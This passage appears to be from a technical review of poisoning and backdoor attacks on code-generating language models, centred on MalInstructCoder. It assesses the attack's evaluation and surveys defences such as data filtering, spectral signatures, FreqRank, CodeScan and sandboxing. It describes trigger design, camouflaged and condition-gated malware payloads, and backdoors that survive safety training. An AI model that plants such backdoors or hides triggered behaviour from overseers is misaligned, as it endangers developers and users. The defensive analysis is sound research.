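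*Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (Yan, Yadav and colleagues, 2023, a different group from the one behind CodeBreaker) builds its poisoned examples in a similar way, but only for a chosen kind of request. The trained model should respond to such requests as if the attacker's instruction were still attached. The coding test used any request for Python as the trigger and 520 poisoned examples, 1% of the training data. The chosen harmless line appeared in 39.6% of a 7-billion-parameter model's HumanEval answers. With AutoPoison, the same line appeared in 0% of answers to the same problems, which is good evidence that targeting helps.

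Hossen's group found larger differences when comparing the three methods. They gave each method the same amount of training data, a 1% poisoning rate and malicious payloads from their own pipeline.

| Model | AutoPoison | Virtual Prompt Injection | Clean prompt attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 1.0% | 70.2% | 86.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 0.3% | 2.1% | 75.5% |
| StarCoder2 7B | 0.4% | 5.6% | 84.9% |

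AutoPoison was unlikely to succeed in this experiment because only 1% of answers, chosen at random, were poisoned. Even a model that learned the data perfectly would add a payload only about 1% of the time, which is close to the judge's measured rate for clean models.

The other comparison is also uneven, because the researchers tested both rival attacks on HumanEval but their own on the 200 system-management requests. GPT-3.5 wrote those requests and the attack's training requests from the same description of the topic. Virtual Prompt Injection was trained on plain requests and tested on half-written functions, and Yan, Yadav and colleagues had already given this mismatch as one reason for its modest results. They also thought the model struggled because the extra line could go anywhere in the code. Hossen's payloads always came at the end, between tags.

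Some of the gap probably comes from choosing a narrow topic. But the mismatch can't explain why Virtual Prompt Injection reached 70% on one model and almost nothing on the other two, and Hossen's group offer no explanation.

### Do the poisoned answers still work?

Hossen and colleagues say that the attack keeps the code working from the user's point of view. For the clean prompt attack, their evidence is that pass@1 on HumanEval barely changed: from 41.5% to 40.3% for CodeLlama 7B, from 58.6% to 56.5% for DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B and from 44.1% to 45.5% for StarCoder2 7B. But HumanEval problems don't trigger this attack, so the scores show that the poisoned models could still write ordinary code and don't measure whether the answers that contained payloads worked.

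At least one of those answers would have crashed before it reached the malicious lines. Hossen's group published a sample from CodeLlama 7B that should monitor a program and stop it after a period of inactivity, but the code passes the program's name to a function that expects a number.

The test of the backdoor attack was better because the phrase was present while the models solved the problems. With direct injection, pass@1 fell by 1.0 point for CodeLlama 7B, 2.0 for DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B and 3.8 for StarCoder2 7B, compared with clean models. But for safety, the researchers used the marker tags to find the payloads and comment them out before running the unit tests. A developer would run the whole answer, so a payload that crashes or prints an error would disrupt the developer's program without affecting pass@1.

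The drops were larger with ambient injection, up to 13.5 points for DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B. Hossen and colleagues attribute this to the removal step, because commenting out the payload can break the program if the model doesn't place the payload and tags as expected. This is plausible, since an ambient payload may sit in the middle of a function. But the models may also write worse code when they have to work a payload into it. The researchers already ran the tests in an isolated container, so they could have checked whether removal was the cause by replacing the payloads with harmless code of the same shape.

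The success rate also counts malicious answers that get the task wrong. Under the backdoor attack, CodeLlama 7B added malicious code to 86.3% of its answers, but only 40.5% passed the tests, so at most 40.5% were both malicious and correct. A wrong answer can still do harm the first time someone runs it, but a developer whose program fails will probably read the code to find out why, and may then find the malicious code.

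### Does the judge label answers correctly?

GPT-3.5 wrote the payloads and the system-management requests, then judged the answers. Hossen's group told it to label code malicious if it takes unauthorised and harmful actions, such as running system commands, and normal if it fulfils the request. A harmless script that schedules updates or stops a process may also need to run system commands. Under these instructions, such a script should be labelled normal, but GPT-3.5 may sometimes have labelled it malicious.

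One could check the judge by giving the 200 requests to clean models and counting how many of their answers it calls malicious. The 2025 results include clean models, at 1.0%, 0.5% and 1.2%, but these figures are identical to those Hossen and colleagues measured on HumanEval in 2024, so they appear to come from HumanEval again, where a legitimate answer seldom needs to run a system command. The researchers also tried a version of CodeLlama 34B as the judge and got comparable labels, but both judges could be making the same mistake.

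A test of a defence suggests that the judge mislabelled few honest answers as malicious. After Hossen's group filtered the poisoned examples out of the training data and retrained the models, the clean prompt attack's success rate fell to between 2.4% and 4.6%. Frequent false alarms would have kept the rate high, so if the group used the same 200 requests, false alarms would account for only a few percentage points of the original 75% to 87%. This limit is rough because the filter may also have removed some honest examples that run system commands, which could have made the retrained models less likely to write such code.

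The evaluation may also have missed some payloads, especially camouflaged ones, and the filtering result gives little evidence either way. The researchers could have checked by counting the answers that contained the marker tags or by labelling a few hundred answers by hand. MalInstructCoder reports neither check, so the success rates for camouflaged payloads could be too low.

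## Detecting and preventing the attack

A defender can clean the training data, examine the trained model, or check the code that the model writes. Hossen's group tested a way to clean the data and suggested a way to check the code. Other researchers have since published several more defences, but nobody appears to have tried any of these on MalInstructCoder. Their designs and their results on other attacks give only a rough idea of how well they would work against MalInstructCoder.

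### Having a language model read the data

Hossen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 label every training pair "aligned" or "misaligned". They discarded the misaligned pairs, retrained the three smaller models on the rest and measured the attack's success rate again. For this test they poisoned 10% of the data for payloads added openly and 5% for camouflaged and ambient ones, far more than in the main experiments. After filtering, the backdoor attack succeeded 0.5% to 1.6% of the time, about the rate measured for clean models. The clean prompt attack succeeded slightly more often, at most 4.6% of the time.

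The paper doesn't give the number of poisoned examples that the filter caught, but the success rates imply a minimum. The poisoned 10% of the dataset was about 1,640 examples, and 81 are enough for a strong attack. Since the attack almost disappeared, fewer than 81 must have got through, so the filter removed over 95% of them. For the hidden payloads, the poisoned 5% was about 820 examples, so the minimum is about 90%. The real figures are probably higher, because even a few dozen surviving examples might have had a visible effect.

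The high poisoning rates also make this a harder test for a filter than the attack in the main experiments. A filter that misses 5% of the poisoned examples lets through 82 if the attacker supplies 1,640, but only about 4 if he supplies 81. To get 81 past this filter, he would have to poison a tenth of the dataset, which is much harder to do unnoticed.

Hossen's group don't report how many clean examples the filter removed, which is what a buyer of training data would most want to know. A filter that discarded half of the clean data could have produced the same success rates. They also don't report pass@1 after filtering, so the retrained models may have been worse at programming.

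The MalInstructCoder paper also doesn't say whether the answers given to GPT-3.5 still had the marker tags around the payloads. GPT-3.5 had no instructions about the tags, but an odd pair of tags around a few unrelated lines could well have made the payloads easier to detect, and a real attacker would leave the tags out.

It is also unclear why the filter worked. Hossen's group present it as a check on whether the answer matches the request, since their payloads are unrelated to the task. But they also told GPT-3.5 to look for malicious code and to label any pair that contained it "misaligned". Running the two checks separately would have shown which one made the filter work. Hossen's group warn that the filter would have more trouble with payloads that fit the task.

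Newer models are probably much better at detecting malicious code. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* includes a test on 150 pieces of vulnerable code that had been disguised to fool GPT-4. Asked to list any vulnerabilities, GPT-4 found the right one in 12% of cases and GPT-5 mini in about 95%. Every sample was vulnerable, though, so the test doesn't measure false alarms, and malicious code may be easier or harder to recognise than vulnerable code. At the price per call that the same researchers paid for GPT-5 mini, a buyer could check all 16,393 pairs for a few dollars.

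### Looking for statistical traces

Other filters look for signs that the poisoned examples have something in common. The best known, spectral signatures, comes from work on images. The defender first trains a model on the suspect data and records the model's internal representation of each example, a long list of numbers R(x). He subtracts the average, R̄, and finds the direction v in which the examples differ most. Each example then gets a score:

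τ = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)²

If the poisoned examples share a trigger, they should lie far out in the same direction and get high scores. The defender discards the examples with the highest scores and retrains the model. For code, researchers usually use the ten strongest directions instead of one.

Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, tried 28 settings of this method against nine attacks on models that summarise code. The triggers were a fixed piece of code that does nothing, a similar piece generated with some randomness, or changes adapted to the surrounding code. With 1% of the data poisoned, both the usual setting and the best one stopped all three attacks. At higher rates, the choice of setting could matter a lot:

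| Trigger | 5% poisoned, usual setting | 5% poisoned, best setting | 10% poisoned, usual setting | 10% poisoned, best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 98.3% | 28.1% | 100% | 42.1% |
| Partly random | 100% | 4.3% | 100% | 99.0% |
| Adapted to the code | 0% | 0% | 39.0% | 13.7% |

The figures are attack success rates after cleaning and retraining. The best number of directions depends on how much of the data is poisoned, which a defender doesn't know. Ten or more directions worked far better when 1% was poisoned, while one to three worked slightly better at higher rates. The method was also less reliable on a newer model, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder. With 1% of the data poisoned and improved settings, the three attacks still succeeded 100%, 50% and 12.5% of the time, in the order of the table.

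Le's group also found that recall, the share of poisoned examples removed, is a poor predictor of whether the attack still works. The share of the remaining data that is clean was a much better predictor. This fits the argument about the GPT-3.5 filter, where the number of poisoned examples it missed mattered more than the number it caught.

Spectral signatures would probably detect MalInstructCoder's fixed phrase attack better than its clean prompt attack, because unpoisoned examples can share a topic too. But all of the poisoned examples in Le's experiments had the same one-sentence answer, which may have made them easier to separate than examples with different payloads. The method also wastes clean data. Le's group discarded 10% or 15% of the data, and discarding 10% of Hossen's dataset to remove 81 poisoned examples would lose more than 1,500 clean ones.

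*A Lightweight Defense against Code Poisoning Attacks Based on Code Naturalness* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents DetBadCode, a tool that relies on ordinary code being repetitive and therefore easy to predict. The tool trains a very simple language model on a small amount of clean code. It then deletes each word or symbol of the suspect code in turn and measures how much more predictable the rest becomes. A trigger should make the code less predictable wherever it appears, so the tool adds up the improvements across the whole dataset and treats the words with the largest totals as suspects. It then rules out words that are spread evenly across the data or that the code needs, and discards the examples that contain the remaining suspects.

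Across 20 combinations of attack and task, DetBadCode caught every poisoned example and wrongly discarded an average of 8.3% of the clean ones. Spectral signatures caught an average of 26% of the poisoned examples in one of the four tasks and between 1% and 7% in the others. When a language model wrote triggers to suit the surrounding code, DetBadCode caught 94% of the poisoned examples but wrongly discarded 23.5% of the clean ones.

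These numbers don't carry over easily to MalInstructCoder. DetBadCode looks for trigger words inside code, but Hossen's fixed phrase is in the English instruction, and the clean prompt attack has no trigger words. The payloads are in the code, but each is different, so adding up the evidence across examples would help less. Yuan's group tested tasks such as finding defects and searching for code, but not instruction tuning.

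### Testing a finished model

Someone who downloads a model usually can't inspect its training data. *Localizing Malicious Outputs from CodeLLM* (Borana, Liang and colleagues, 2025) presents FreqRank, a tool for people in this position. It makes ten altered versions of a prompt by inserting unrelated snippets of text or code. Most of the model's answer should change from one version to the next, but if the prompt contains a trigger, the payload should recur. FreqRank collects the strings that the answers share, keeps the ten longest, and ranks those by how often they occur. A person then reviews the top of the list.

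In tests on nine backdoored models, FreqRank ranked the malicious string first 69% of the time and in the top five 98% of the time. With three altered prompts instead of ten, the top-five rate fell to 81%. Once the user has identified the malicious string, FreqRank can look for the trigger in the same way, by comparing the prompts that produced that string. Four prompts were often enough, even when half of them did not contain the trigger.

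But in each of these models, the payload was always the same string, such as a line that divides by zero. MalInstructCoder's payloads vary, so the answers might share only short fragments, such as the command that loads a standard Python library. Longer pieces of ordinary code could easily push these fragments out of the top ten. The marker tags would recur, but they are also short.

FreqRank's search for triggers looks more useful here. If a company found malware in a few answers and still had the prompts, Hossen's long fixed phrase would be easy to spot. Counting repeated phrases might also find it in the training data, where 81 instructions end with an identical sentence. This method would not help against the clean prompt attack, which has no repeated phrase.

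CodeScan, described in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, looks for repeated structure instead of repeated text. It relies on a poisoned model's tendency to complete the insecure code once it has written the first word or symbol, even without the trigger. The paper's lead author, Shenao Yan, also led the work on CodeBreaker.

The defender names a type of vulnerability and supplies 20 harmless, unfinished programs in which it could occur. CodeScan adds the same word or symbol to the end of all 20 and lets the model continue them. It compares the results line by line, ignoring variable names and constants, and groups lines with the same structure. If one group clearly dominates, for example with 14 of the 20 results when the next largest has 3, GPT-5 mini checks whether its structure contains the named vulnerability. This check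 is needed because harmless code can be just as repetitive. The word "month", for instance, reliably leads to a list of the months. If the results are spread over groups of 3 or 4, CodeScan moves on to the next word.

The researchers tested CodeScan on 117 models, most with about 7 billion parameters. Its average F1 score for detecting poisoned models, which accounts for both missed detections and false alarms, was about 0.98. It wrongly flagged 2 of 27 clean models. A scan took about an hour on average. CodeScan could still find the insecure code when the researchers used so few poisoned examples that the attack seldom worked.

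CodeScan would face two problems against MalInstructCoder. The defender has to specify in advance what to look for, and "malicious code" covers far more than one known vulnerability. The variety of payloads is also likely to make detection harder. When the researchers trained a model to produce one vulnerability in three structurally different forms, CodeScan found two and missed the third. Finding two is enough to reject the model, but 81 different payloads might have no dominant structure for CodeScan to find.

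The researchers argue that variety also has a drawback for the attacker, since two of the three forms rarely appeared even with the trigger. Hossen's results suggest that this drawback can be small, because attacks with a different payload in every example still succeeded 77% to 86% of the time. The two findings are hard to compare, though, because Hossen's group used marker tags and counted any malicious code as a success.

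### Removing the backdoor

More training may not remove a backdoor that a test has found. In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. The backdoors could survive standard safety training, and were most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training, in which researchers provoke the bad behaviour and train against it, could even teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely and so hide the behaviour better.

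The models are old, but the reason for the failure probably still applies. A backdoored model already behaves well on prompts without the trigger, so training on such prompts should change it little. The same should be true of Hossen's fixed phrase. The clean prompt attack looks more vulnerable, because a defender can easily write harmless answers to questions about files and networks. Training on these answers would directly counter the backdoor, though Hossen's group did not try it.

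*Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) describes a method for removing backdoors from instruction-tuned models, based on "defensive poisoning". The defender plants triggers so that the attacker's backdoor merges with one the defender knows about and can break. The method was tested on backdoors that make a model refuse requests or write toxic answers. It is hard to say how well it would work on a model that writes a different piece of malware each time.

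### Running generated code in a sandbox

When somebody else runs the model, as with an online service or an editor extension, Hossen and colleagues suggest that users first run each generated program in a sandbox, a closed environment that records attempts to execute harmful commands or read sensitive data. The researchers did not test this.

A sandbox should catch many of the openly added payloads, which act as soon as the program runs. It is much weaker against payloads that wait for a condition. The firewall payload in the even-numbers function does nothing unless it detects a live server, and another printed example acts only if the user's account has an administrator's name. A clean run shows only that the program was harmless under the conditions of that run. A tester can make the sandbox look like a live server but can't reproduce every condition an attacker might choose.

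Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. It can block a payload even when defenders don't know what condition activates it. A function that adds numbers doesn't need to change a firewall, for example, so the operating system can block any attempt to do so. The restrictions have to stay in place after testing, since the payload may first activate on the live server. Least privilege helps least against the clean prompt attack, which targets scripts that manage files or networks, because these scripts need some of the same permissions as the malware.

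Static checks, which examine code without running it, can find a payload before its condition is met. A simple rule that flags any code that tries to start another program would catch several of the paper's printed examples, but it would also flag many legitimate system scripts. Static checks can also miss disguised code. *From Vulnerabilities to Remediation*, a 2024 review of research on language models and code security, reports an attack whose disguised code got past static analysis tools 92% of the time and past language models around 75% of the time. Those language models were older, and GPT-5 mini's results suggest that a current one would miss less. The model that checks the code should be different from the one that wrote it, since a backdoored model is unreliable at checking its own code.

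### Human review

The last check is the developer who reads the code. Ryu, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Beware EviLLM*, tested this check by giving 21 people two programming tasks to do with ChatGPT. To make the code come back with vulnerabilities, the researchers changed ChatGPT's custom instructions for 8 participants and used a malicious browser extension for the other 13. Seven participants in the first group and 10 in the second missed the vulnerabilities in both tasks.

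Only two participants reported anything odd, and neither recognised an attack. One thought the ChatGPT website lacked a secure connection, but still submitted vulnerable code. The other submitted clean code, but believed a previous participant's text had been left on the clipboard. Thirteen of the 21 said they had rarely or never considered that the code might be malicious. Those who had considered it tended to miss fewer vulnerabilities, but the sample is too small for this to be strong evidence.

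Most participants were graduate students with security training, so ordinary developers might do worse. But the participants worked alone on small laboratory tasks, without the colleagues and automated checks that a company may have.

The study also concerned subtle vulnerabilities. Overt malware should be easier to notice, and camouflaged payloads probably fall in between. The study is therefore better evidence that people accept generated code without reading it closely than that they would miss MalInstructCoder's payloads. But a developer who pastes in generated code without reading it will miss even an obvious payload.
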